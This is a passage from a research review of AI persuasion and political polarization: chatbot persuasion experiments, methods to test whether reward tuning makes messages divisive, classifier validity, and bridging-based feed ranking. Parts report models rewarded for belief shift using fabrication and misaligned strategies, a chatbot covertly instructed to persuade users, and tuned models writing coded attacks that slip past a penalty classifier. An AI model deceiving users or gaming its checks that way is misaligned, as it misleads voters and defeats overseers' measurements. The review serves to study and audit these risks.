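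The result for facts may not hold for every political goal. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. In that work, a conversation's effect on attitudes could also be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. A model tuned on turnout or party donations might therefore learn different tactics from one tuned on opinions.

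Most of the change in opinion had also faded when the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A model tuned on opinions measured immediately after a conversation may not learn what produces lasting change.

Opinions about candidates are closer to votes than opinions about policies are. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. They ran experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters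 moved about ten points toward the model's candidate.

Lin and colleagues also found that the models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques, and were usually polite. In all three countries, models supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. The effects show that a model can change candidate preferences without vilifying the other side. But nobody had tuned these models on voters' responses. Their politeness reflected their instructions and ordinary training, so it does not establish that attacks would have put voters off.

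### Feelings toward political opponents

Changing someone's opinion of a policy doesn't necessarily change their opinion of the people who disagree. Argyle and colleagues measured both in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which reports two experiments with 3,681 Americans in May 2024. GPT-4 tried to change each person's view of immigration or of politics in school classrooms. Some people read a single message, and others had a six-turn conversation. In one version of the conversation, the model asked questions that might lead people to persuade themselves, without offering any arguments. This approach was often the least effective, much like deep canvassing in the British study.

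The arguments moved people toward the other side's position, but their effects on respect for opponents were weaker and less consistent. The researchers asked participants whether people who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect. These ratings rose significantly only after the conversations about schools, where GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of diversity. On immigration, people moderated their views without thinking better of their opponents. Rewarding a model for changing beliefs could therefore reduce issue polarization without changing affective polarization. The researchers avoided explicit references to political groups in the messages, so the result may not hold for messages that include them.

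Chatbots can improve partisans' feelings toward the other party more when researchers design them to represent that party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 500 American partisans spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the other party how that party thinks about the environment. Afterwards, they felt 4.3 points warmer toward the party on the feeling thermometer than before. The study had no control group, so part of the change may have come from participants answering the same question twice or guessing the study's purpose.

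Randomized experiments with Democrats found larger immediate effects. In one, those who had talked with a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 points, compared with 17 among those who had debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot. In another, with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by nearly ten points compared with a similar control. About one point remained a week later, which was not distinguishable from zero in the main analysis, although an analysis of people's rankings found a small lasting effect.

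The chatbots seem to have worked largely by correcting mistaken beliefs about the other party. Before the conversation, Democrats believed that the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly consumption, when the average Republican moderately supported it. The Republican chatbot's answers were more extreme than those of real Republicans, but they were closer to the truth than what Democrats had believed. In a separate experiment on immigration, people who had talked with a chatbot from the other party were more willing to talk with a real opponent. Given a choice between talking with an opponent and reflecting on their own death for three minutes, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% of the control group.

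A chatbot posing as a member of the other party can also warm people's feelings toward that party by agreeing with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,983 Americans to a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Among people whose chatbot agreed with them, those who talked with one from the other party felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party than those who talked with one from their own. A chatbot from people's own party that disagreed with them also narrowed the gap between their feelings toward the two parties, mainly by making them cooler toward their own. The effects on warmth had disappeared at a follow-up at least four weeks later.

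These experiments show what a chatbot can do when instructed, but training on common measures of success would not necessarily produce the same behaviour. The conversations that most reduced dislike in Kim and colleagues' experiment were less satisfying to participants, so training a chatbot on user ratings could teach it to avoid them. Those conversations did not change how extreme participants' own policy views were, so rewarding belief change would do little to encourage them. A campaign could also instruct a chatbot to portray the other party at its most contemptuous, which might well make people feel colder towards that party, though none of these experiments tested this.

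### From paid surveys to ordinary use

Survey experiments ensure that participants have the persuasive conversation. In everyday use, people rarely ask a chatbot about a given political issue and can stop talking whenever they like. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

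Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Among people who had used an ordinary version of the chatbot, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical ballot proposal for monthly payments of $1,500, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the smaller one is indistinguishable from zero.

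The main problem was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had chosen an issue connected to jobs and money and, after five weeks, added economic news and suggested questions to the app. But even among users who received an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and users with more opportunities for such arguments were no more persuaded. When the chatbot did raise basic income, it typically used 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation, so it had little room for the facts that persuade people in longer conversations.

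Users were also more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although their actual use did not fall detectably. Velez and colleagues then generated openly persuasive replies to 437 of the same opening messages and used a reward model that predicts user preferences to score both these and the original, subtle replies. The subtle replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. A company that tunes its chatbot on user approval would therefore tend to make it less openly persuasive.

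A company determined to influence its users might change their views more than this experiment suggests. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's arguments restrained and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers expected even smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

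Campaigns that text voters can raise the subject themselves, but they still need voters to reply. Vector Political's figures imply that between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 voters texted exchange ten or more messages. If each of those conversations worked as well as the open one in the basic income experiment, the campaign would gain one to four supporters per 1,000 voters texted. That estimate is probably too high, because voters have stronger opinions about candidates than about basic income, but the gain could still decide a close race.

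The need for a reply could also change which tactics win. Researchers who pay people to talk can compare arguments without having to attract anyone's attention first. A campaign that tuned its model on votes from everyone it texted would reward both starting conversations and persuading people during them. Facts seem to work best during the conversation, but an attack might work better as the opening text, given how often hostile posts draw replies on social media. No published experiment has tuned a model on both getting replies and persuading people with real voters.

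## How to measure whether a system has learned divisive tactics

A system has learned divisive tactics if tuning it on a success signal, such as votes or engagement, makes its messages more divisive than they would have been without that signal. Existing studies have tested only parts of this definition. El and Zou compared language models before and after training, but they looked for populist slogans rather than hostility to an out-group. Milli and colleagues did measure out-group hostility, though they could not change Twitter's ranking formula. A full test would measure out-group hostility before and after training, and would also need a control model and a survey of real readers.

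### A procedure for testing a language model

1. Choose one success signal and one audience before training starts. "Votes" is too vague, but "the share of registered voters in the district who prefer this statement to another for the same candidate" is specific enough.
2. Set aside prompts, such as candidate biographies, that the model will not see in training. Generate messages from them before training, at several points during it and at the end, with the same instructions each time.
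3. Train a control model in the same way, but with rewards that carry no information. In rejection fine-tuning, a coin flip picks the winning message. In reinforcement learning, the developers shuffle the rewards among messages written for the same prompt.
4. Remove anything that identifies which model wrote a message, mix the messages together and label them using a written codebook.
5. Compare the tuned model with the control, prompt by prompt.
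6. Show messages from both models to randomly assigned people and measure how their feelings toward the other party change.

The control is necessary because training a model on its own writing can change its style even when the rewards are meaningless. Suppose 20% of messages are divisive before training, 22% afterwards in the control model and 27% in the tuned model. The success signal then accounts for five points of the tuned model's seven-point increase. Repeating the training several times would show how much the result varies from run to run, which researchers can't learn from one trained model, however many messages they sample. Sampling messages during training matters because the covariance between divisiveness and reward can change sign as tuning gets stronger.

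### Estimating the covariance before training

Before training, developers can predict whether it will make a model's messages more or less divisive. They generate many messages per prompt with the untuned model, label each message for divisiveness, score it with the success signal, and calculate the covariance between divisiveness and score for each prompt. A positive covariance predicts that training will increase divisiveness on that prompt.

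Suppose the model writes 40 messages for the hospital candidate, and 20 voters compare each one with another message. The eight divisive messages average 11 votes and the other 32 average 9.75. The covariance between divisiveness and votes is the divisive share times the remaining share times the difference in average votes, or 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.2. If the covariance is also positive on average over all prompts, light tuning should make divisive messages more common.

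Calculating the covariance separately for each prompt avoids a common error. When the reward is belief shift, some candidates are easier to promote than others, and if those candidates also have combative biographies, attacks will seem to raise the reward when the difference is due to the candidate. Wei and colleagues addressed this problem in their simulated trials by subtracting the effects of each case and each prompt. To estimate the uncertainty of each correlation, they recalculated it 100 times, leaving out a different case each time.

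An untuned model may write too few attacks to measure. In some of the 8,800 attempts, Wei and colleagues told their models to use only one named strategy, which made rare strategies more common. These messages can help estimate the difference in reward, but developers have to use ordinary prompts to measure the share of divisive messages. Developers can also write pairs of messages that differ by one hostile sentence. If the hostile version scores higher, the hostility itself earns reward, rather than something that usually accompanies it.

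### Classifiers and language-model judges

Researchers can label messages in several ways, each of which measures something slightly different from divisive tactics. Milli and colleagues asked readers and GPT-4 the same question about hostility, which was broad enough to include fair criticism. In the chronological timelines, GPT-4 flagged 6.3% of tweets and readers flagged 8.5%. Engagement ranking raised both figures by about three percentage points, though GPT-4 and the readers may not have flagged the same tweets. Their estimates differed more for anger. Among political tweets, the ranking increased anger by 1.47 standard deviations according to GPT-4 and by 0.75 according to readers.

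Piccardi and colleagues used a wider measure in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. It covers eight "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity":

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisanship
- social distrust
- social distance
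- biased evaluation of politicized facts

The classifier's scores correlated highly with human judgements, and moving the posts it identified changed how readers felt about the other party. This is evidence that it detects content with real effects. But it could flag a post that opposes a bipartisan deal without insulting anyone, and it could miss an attack on a religious minority that has nothing to do with parties.

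The choice of comparison feed matters as much as the classifier. In a related feed experiment, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) found that removing posts that conflicted with democratic attitudes, or ranking them lower, reduced partisan animosity compared with an engagement feed but made no measurable difference compared with a chronological feed.

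Brady, Doyle and colleagues needed to detect intergroup, moral and emotional content in their Bluesky experiment. The supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a dictionary that gives each of 72,287 words a probability of belonging to each category. In a test on 1,200 words, its ratings matched people's about as well as one person's ratings matched everyone else's (correlations of 0.67 and 0.66). It did much worse on whole posts, classifying 82% correctly for moral content, 76% for emotional content and only 62% for intergroup content. Guessing would have scored 50%. A word such as "Republicans" means different things in different sentences, so the test on single words didn't reliably show how well the dictionary would classify posts.

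The language model that replaced the intergroup classifier was 80% accurate. This figure may be too high, because the researchers took the examples in its prompt from the same human-coded sample used to test it. Accuracy on a balanced sample can also be misleading when the content is rare. Suppose 10% of posts are about social groups, and a classifier correctly labels 80% of those posts and 80% of the rest. Out of 100 posts, it would flag eight correctly and 18 wrongly.

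Coded identity appeals are hard for all these tools to detect. "We want neighbours who share our values" may be an attack on newcomers in one town and a pleasantry in another. Software that looks for insults or party names will miss the attack, and a human coder from outside the town may miss it too. Researchers should therefore test their tools on a set of coded appeals and a set of accurate but damaging criticisms, and report the error rate for each.

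Language-model judges can follow a codebook and consider context, and recent ones do this fairly well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with three political science PhD students on tasks from 14 published papers. Recent models' labels matched the students' about as often as the students' labels matched each other's, and they differed mostly on texts that the students also labeled differently. Clearer codebooks reduced disagreement among the students and among the more capable models. Researchers can therefore have several models label the messages and have people read those on which the labels differ.

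*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that agreement among labelers does not make a label valid when the concept is contested, as with hate speech. Language models tend to agree with each other more than people do, so using them as labelers can hide real disagreement among people. The same objection applies to divisive tactics, since Democrats and Republicans may disagree about whether an attack on one party is fair. Researchers could recruit labelers from both parties and report each group's labels separately. If tuning increases the share of messages that both groups call divisive, the finding doesn't depend on one party's view.

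### Sampling error in the simulated election

The number of messages matters as much as the quality of the labels. In El and Zou's simulated election, the share of Qwen's statements with populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 30.0% after rejection fine-tuning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need this many independent messages from each version of the model:

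n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.1957 + 0.2100) / 0.033² ≈ 2,900

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after training, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 candidates. If the two sets of 1,024 statements were independent, the difference divided by its standard error would be

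z = 0.033 / √(0.4057 / 1,024) = 0.033 / 0.0199 ≈ 1.7

This z is below 1.96, so the rise is not statistically significant by this test. If training had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 7.2. Llama's rise with the same training and voters, from 23.0% to 24.5%, has a z of only 0.8.

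Pairing the statements by candidate could give a clearer answer, because both versions of the model wrote about the same people. A combative biography probably leads to populist statements from both versions, and comparing each candidate's two statements removes that shared variation. Only candidates whose label changed then matter:

z = (number that became populist − number that stopped being populist) / √(total number that changed)

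Suppose 122 candidates' statements became populist and 88 stopped being populist. The difference of 34 is still 3.3% of 1,024, but z is now 34/√210, or 2.3, which is significant. If the two labels for each candidate were unrelated, about 225 statements would become populist and 191 would stop being populist, and z would be 1.7 again. El and Zou report the overall percentages but not these counts. Generating ten statements per candidate would also help, provided the researchers average each candidate's results before testing the difference, because statements from the same biography are not independent.

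The standard deviations in the paper measure how much GPT-4o's answers varied when it judged the same statements three times. For the untrained Qwen model, it found populism in 26.5%, 26.5% and 27.0% of statements, a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Drawing 1,024 new candidates would add variation of about 1.4 points. In their summary, El and Zou report that the average rise with biographical voters is about seven standard deviations from zero, but because those deviations reflect only the judge's consistency, they don't show whether the rise would recur with other candidates.

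Populism rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, which is more convincing than any single result. The eight results are not independent, though, because the trained models share untrained versions as a baseline.

### Errors by the populism judge

El and Zou checked their populism judge against human labels on only 20 statements. The judge flagged all ten that people considered populist and two of the ten that they did not. That suggests a false-positive rate of 20%, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%.

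False positives would not create a rise if their rate were the same before and after training. If the judge wrongly labeled 20% of non-populist statements as populist both times and missed no populist ones, the true share of populist statements would have risen from 8.4% to 12.5%, a slightly larger increase than the one measured. But training could change the error rate. If the trained model wrote in a livelier style that the judge mistook for populism, an increase in the false positive rate from 20% to 24% would be enough to explain the whole result.

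*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking a language model's errors separately for each class of text and measuring how they distort the final result, instead of relying on average accuracy. For this experiment, people would need to label statements from both the untrained and the trained model. Estimating a 20% false-positive rate to within two percentage points would take about 1,500 non-populist statements from each model.

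In a larger check by Wei and colleagues, human reviewers examined the judge's verdicts on 30 persuasion attempts for all 11 misaligned strategies and agreed with 95% of them. Since most strategies were absent from most attempts, a lot of agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. But the reviewers saw the judge's answers before giving their own, which may have influenced them. The check also covered only untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies, not the models rewarded only for belief shift, whose output contained the most fabrication.

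### Separate classifiers for training and evaluation

Developers who use a classifier to penalize divisive messages during training need a different one to evaluate the result. A model can lower its score on the original classifier either by writing fewer attacks or by writing attacks that the classifier misses, and that score can't show which happened.

Suppose 20 of 100 messages are divisive before training, and the classifier detects 16 of them but misses four coded appeals. After the system is trained with the penalty, the classifier detects two divisive messages and misses 15 coded appeals. The classifier's count has fallen from 16 to two, but the actual number of divisive messages has fallen only from 20 to 17.

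Wei and colleagues used the same Qwen model as the juror, as the judge that imposed the penalty and as the auditor that counted misaligned strategies afterwards. Some of the reduction they measured could therefore come from misaligned strategies that the Qwen model failed to detect. El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini for their voters and GPT-4o for their judge, two models from the same company that may share blind spots.

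A good evaluation classifier comes from a different developer, uses differently worded instructions and has its own human labels. Developers also have to avoid using it to choose between versions of the model. If they train 20 versions and release the one with the lowest score, they have again selected for messages that the classifier misses.

### Measuring effects on readers

Labels describe messages, so only a survey can establish whether the messages make readers more hostile. The Bluesky study used several measures that researchers could also use to compare a tuned model's messages with a control's:

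| Measure | What people answer | Basis for trusting it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling thermometer | How they feel about the other party, from 0 to 100 | Long use in national surveys; it moved in the reranking experiment on X | Whether dislike leads to any action |
| Political sectarianism | Nine questions about distance, aversion and moral condemnation | Questions from an earlier published scale | Hostility to groups other than parties |
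| Perceived norms | How each party feels about the other, and how acceptable others find toxic posts | Researchers can compare the answers with what people actually report | The person's own feelings |
| Democratic rights | Whether they would still vote for their party's candidate after an antidemocratic proposal | Questions from earlier research | Actual behaviour, since the candidates are hypothetical |

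The proposals in the last row are to close polling stations in areas that support the other party, ignore rulings by that party's judges, prosecute journalists who accuse politicians without naming their sources, and refuse to accept an election loss. People might keep supporting a candidate who proposes these things because they care more about abortion or taxes than because they want to deny opponents their rights. The questions therefore measure how much people will tolerate for their party, which is related to hostility but not the same.

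Researchers need more than one of these measures because one can change while another does not. On Bluesky, the engagement feed changed how much animosity people perceived but did not detectably change their own. A follow-up survey some weeks later can also show whether an effect lasts, which Milli and colleagues could not learn from questions asked after each tweet.

Detecting a two-point difference on the thermometer takes about 2,450 people in each group if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Measuring feelings beforehand as well could reduce this to about 900 if the before and after ratings have a correlation of 0.8. The readers should include both the people being attacked and the candidate's supporters, since a message may please one and anger the other. Each model should contribute many messages, because a difference between two messages may reflect only their topics.

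### What outside auditors need to see

Outside auditors can measure how divisive a system's messages are by collecting enough of them. To find out whether tuning made them more divisive, they also need to know:

- the success signal, including any weights, and when the company changed it
- whose responses count toward it
- which drafts the system rejected, with their scores
- what the untuned version produces from the same prompts
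- who received each message

Access to the reward model would be especially valuable, even if the company kept everything else secret. Auditors could submit pairs of messages that differ only by one hostile sentence and see which scores higher.

How much auditors can learn without a company's help depends on the system. Milli and colleagues needed no cooperation from Twitter because participants could share their own timelines, but the researchers couldn't tell which part of the ranking formula caused the hostility. Bluesky's posts and code are public, so Brady, Doyle and colleagues could sample about 100,000 posts a day as a baseline. Campaign chatbots are much harder to audit because their conversations are private. Auditors would have to recruit voters willing to share theirs.

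An average over those conversations could also hide hostility that only a few users see, just as only a few users received harmful advice in the 2024 experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. Auditors should therefore examine messages sent to different kinds of recipients, including strong partisans, and report the results for each group separately.

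## Ranking feeds by signals other than engagement

If ranking by engagement promotes hostile posts, a platform can rank by something else. Researchers have tried ranking by what users say they want, values that users choose, approval from opposing groups, and software ratings of how constructive a post sounds. Where they measured hostility, ranking by these signals usually reduced it compared with ranking by engagement. The largest field test also reduced dislike between the parties, but only slightly.

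Four invented posts about the hospital show how the rules differ. The readers are split evenly between two parties, the Blues and the Reds. A reader approves of a post if they would upvote it.

| Post | Reactions per 100 views | Blues who approve | Reds who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: "The Reds don't care if you die. Stop them before they close our hospital." | 30 | 60% | 2% |
| Distance: "The next emergency room is 40 miles away. Here is what keeping ours would cost." | 12 | 55% | 40% |
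| Interpreter: "The hospital has no interpreter, so my mother signed a form she couldn't read." | 10 | 45% | 15% |
| Thanks: "Thank you to the nurses who worked through the storm." | 8 | 35% | 35% |

Engagement ranking puts the attack first and the thank-you last.

### What users say they want

The simplest alternative is to ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues used the answers from their 2023 Twitter audit to build a new timeline for each participant from the same twenty or so tweets the participant had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the timeline, with ties broken at random.

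About 9.3% of the tweets in this timeline were hostile to the author's out-group, down from 11.6% under engagement ranking but still above the chronological level. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side barely changed, from 34% of political tweets under engagement ranking to 33%. This timeline also had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side.

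With the invented posts, for example, a Red reader says no to the attack post, so it drops to the bottom of that reader's feed. A Blue reader may say yes to both the attack post and the distance post, so the two tie for first place.

Milli and colleagues also tried subtracting half a point from every hostile tweet's score. For the Blue reader, the attack then scores 0.5 and falls behind the distance post, but it still ranks above anything the reader is indifferent to. The penalty cut hostility toward the reader's out-group to 17% of political tweets, and hostile tweets overall to 5.4%. Readers wanted the selected tweets just as much as before, so there were other tweets that could replace the hostile ones.

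These results come from re-sorting a small pool of tweets, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking. A platform has far more posts to choose from, perhaps including polite ones from the other side that readers would welcome. Nobody used the new timelines, so the test can't show how they would affect viewing time.

Stated preferences may also be aspirational. Someone who asks for serious budget reporting may scroll past it. Asking about a tweet the person has just read reduces this problem, because the answer concerns a real example rather than an ideal. However, Kim and colleagues, who studied young adults' news feeds, point out that platforms can't ask about every post, and that answers about a few posts are hard to generalize. A platform would have to predict most of the answers. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend combining surveys with engagement data.

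### Values that users choose

A platform could instead ask users once about their values and apply the answers to every post. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built such a system on Schwartz's 19 basic values. A language model labels the values that a post expresses, and users decide how much to promote or demote each one. In essence, the score is

score = Σ (user's weight for a value × how strongly the post expresses it)

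Suppose a reader gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance (power over other people) a weight of −0.5. If the interpreter post scores 0.6 for caring and 0 for dominance, it totals 0.6. If the attack scores 0.3 for caring and 0.8 for dominance, it totals 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1. A reader who reversed the two weights would see the attack first.

Two experiments tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by their own values. In one, with 141 participants, a questionnaire determined how much weight each value received. In the other, 250 participants set the weights themselves and watched their feed change. Each person then saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed and tried to pick out the one ranked by values. Participants could tell the two apart, but less easily when they had combined many values.

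The value-based feeds' rankings were almost uncorrelated with X's. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's τ was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. At that level, two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time. This fits Epstein and colleagues' finding that X amplifies posts at odds with many users' values.

Neither experiment measured hostility or feelings toward opponents, and a reader who promotes security in their feed might get both flood warnings and attacks on immigrants. Individual control can protect speech that a central rule would suppress. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from members of minority groups that platforms had mistaken their posts about racism for hate speech. But the researchers acknowledge that the same tool could let a company or government impose its own values on everyone.

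### Approval from opposing groups

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people from opposing groups both approve of, but the order depends on the formula. One version scores a post by the lower of the two groups' approval rates. It ranks the distance post first with 40%, followed by the thank-you with 35%, the interpreter post with 15% and the attack with 2%. Another version scores a post by how evenly the two groups approve of it. It ranks the thank-you first because 35% of each party approves of it, but a post that only 3% of each party liked would tie with it.

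The objection that bridging rewards bland posts therefore applies most strongly to the second version, which ignores how many people approve. The first version can still favour pleasantries, but a useful post with wide support can rank above them.

Minority grievances are a harder problem. The interpreter post ranks third under both versions, although it may be the one the hospital most needs to read. Few Blues or Reds need an interpreter, so those who do have little effect on either party's approval rate. A platform could count them as a third group whose approval matters, but someone would have to decide which groups to count.

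### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, which X launched publicly in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system decides which notes to display but does not rank the feed.

It needs no information about anyone's party. It infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings through matrix factorization, a method that explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and item. *Birdwatch* (2022) gives the formula:

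predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is rater u's generosity, and i_n is the helpfulness of note n. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side, so it accounts for approval that comes from shared views. X displays a note if i_n, the helpfulness that remains, is at least 0.40.

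For a simplified example, set μ and i_u to zero, and let every Blue rater have f_u = −1 and every Red rater f_u = 1. Counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, suppose that only Blues have rated a note and all found it helpful. The note could be helpful to everyone (i_n = 1, f_n = 0) or merely pleasing to Blues (i_n = 0, f_n = −1), and both explanations fit the ratings. The algorithm chooses between them with a penalty on large numbers:

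penalty = 0.15 × i_n² + 0.03 × f_n²

Because the model penalizes helpfulness (i_n) five times as heavily as viewpoint (f_n), the fit with the smallest penalty is i_n = 1/6 and f_n = −5/6. The note scores about 0.17 and stays hidden. If the Reds then rate it helpful too, shared viewpoint can no longer explain the ratings, and i_n rises toward 1.

If all the Reds reject the note instead, i_n settles near 0.5, the average of the two sides. That would clear the threshold, so a note can pass the core formula without support from both sides. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's full system has further checks, one of which requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5. This note would narrowly fail that check.

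This caution delays good notes, and misleading posts can keep spreading in the meantime. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty works like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. A note that would eventually settle at 0.5 has a score of 0.5 × k/(k + 9) after k ratings, so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. A note that would settle at 0.8 needs nine.

X also places viewpoints on a single line, although *Two Fault Lines* reports that X expects to add dimensions as its data grow. If the line mostly separates left from right, a note that Blues and Reds both like can count as consensus even if nearly everyone who needs an interpreter objects to it.

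Raters also face some pressure to conform. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) notes that people who rate a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if the algorithm classifies it as unhelpful. That gives them a reason to predict the classification instead of reporting their own opinion. Coordinated groups can also try to fake agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines this risk, and X tries to limit it by detecting cliques of raters.

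### A comparison of five rankings

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared bridging with four other rankings, and published a fuller version in 2026. In May 2023 they asked 500 Americans to upvote, downvote or pass on 72 short arguments about six topics. In June, about 1,000 other people, half of them liberal and half conservative, gave their opinion on each topic from 0 to 100, read three of its 12 arguments and answered again. The ranking assigned to each person determined which three:

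| Ranking | Arguments shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | The most upvotes and downvotes combined |
| Personalized engagement | The most upvotes from the reader's own side |
| Bridging | The most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | The most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side |

The last ranking prioritizes arguments that the reader's side neglects and the other side values, which may contain inconvenient facts. It addresses a weakness of bridging, because agreement is not always desirable. For example, people can all agree on how far the sea will rise by 2100 and all be wrong. Burton and colleagues therefore judged answers on three topics, including whether religion has been good for humanity, by how closely people agreed. They judged answers on the other three, including whether July 2023 would be the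 hottest July on record, by accuracy.

Ranking feeds by personalized engagement produced more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking. In the first stage, people upvoted 57% of arguments that matched their existing opinion and 24% of those that contradicted it, so a feed built from one side's upvotes mostly repeats that side's case. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, from the University of Copenhagen, reports that participants still rated these feeds as more insightful. A platform that chose its ranking based on users' opinions of their feeds might therefore keep the most polarizing one.

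Bridging increased agreement on some topics but not others. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports partial support for both bridging and intelligence-based ranking, with neither better in every situation. The experiment concerned issue polarization, not dislike of opponents, and each feed had only three posts. It also used the balance formula, which can select arguments that hardly anyone likes. A version based on the lower approval rate might have done better.

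### Misjudging how others behave

People also learn what is normal from their feeds. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, Brady and colleagues ran four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. They tracked moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own group, a broader category than divisive tactics. Engagement ranking made such posts more common in the feed, and participants overestimated how often people posted them. Participants who overestimated this were more inclined to post such material themselves.

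A bridging algorithm reduced these posts, but participants then underestimated how common some of them were. Suppose 20 of every 100 posts people write are angry. If an engagement-ranked feed shows 35 angry posts per 100 and a bridging feed shows 8, readers of either feed will misjudge how angry their community is. Believing that others are calm could encourage people to be calm themselves, but they could also fail to notice that many of their neighbours are furious about the hospital, perhaps with good reason.

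A platform could correct the impression without changing the ranking, for example by stating what share of users had posted about an issue and how they felt. The experiments did not test this.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest field test of alternative rankings grew out of a contest, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), which offered $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested three of the entries and two algorithms they chose themselves on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time.

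The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of the five algorithms or to a control group, which kept the platforms' usual rankings. A browser extension changed the feeds on participants' computers between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the presidential election, and just before the inauguration. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

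The table shows each algorithm's effect compared with the control group. The polarization index combines feeling thermometer ratings of both parties with how comfortable people are having friends in each. A negative number means less polarization. The last three columns give the change in minutes of use per day. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Polarization (standard deviations) | Facebook | Reddit | X |
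|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insulting or outraged ones down | −0.042† | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | −0.011 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |
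| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044† | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |

All five estimates point toward less polarization. Together, the algorithms reduced the index by 0.027 standard deviations, which is statistically significant. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party, about 40 points on average, narrowed by 1.5 points, though this change is not significant at the 5% level on its own. Stray and colleagues compare it with two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. About half of the narrowing seems to come from people cooling toward their own party rather than warming to the other.

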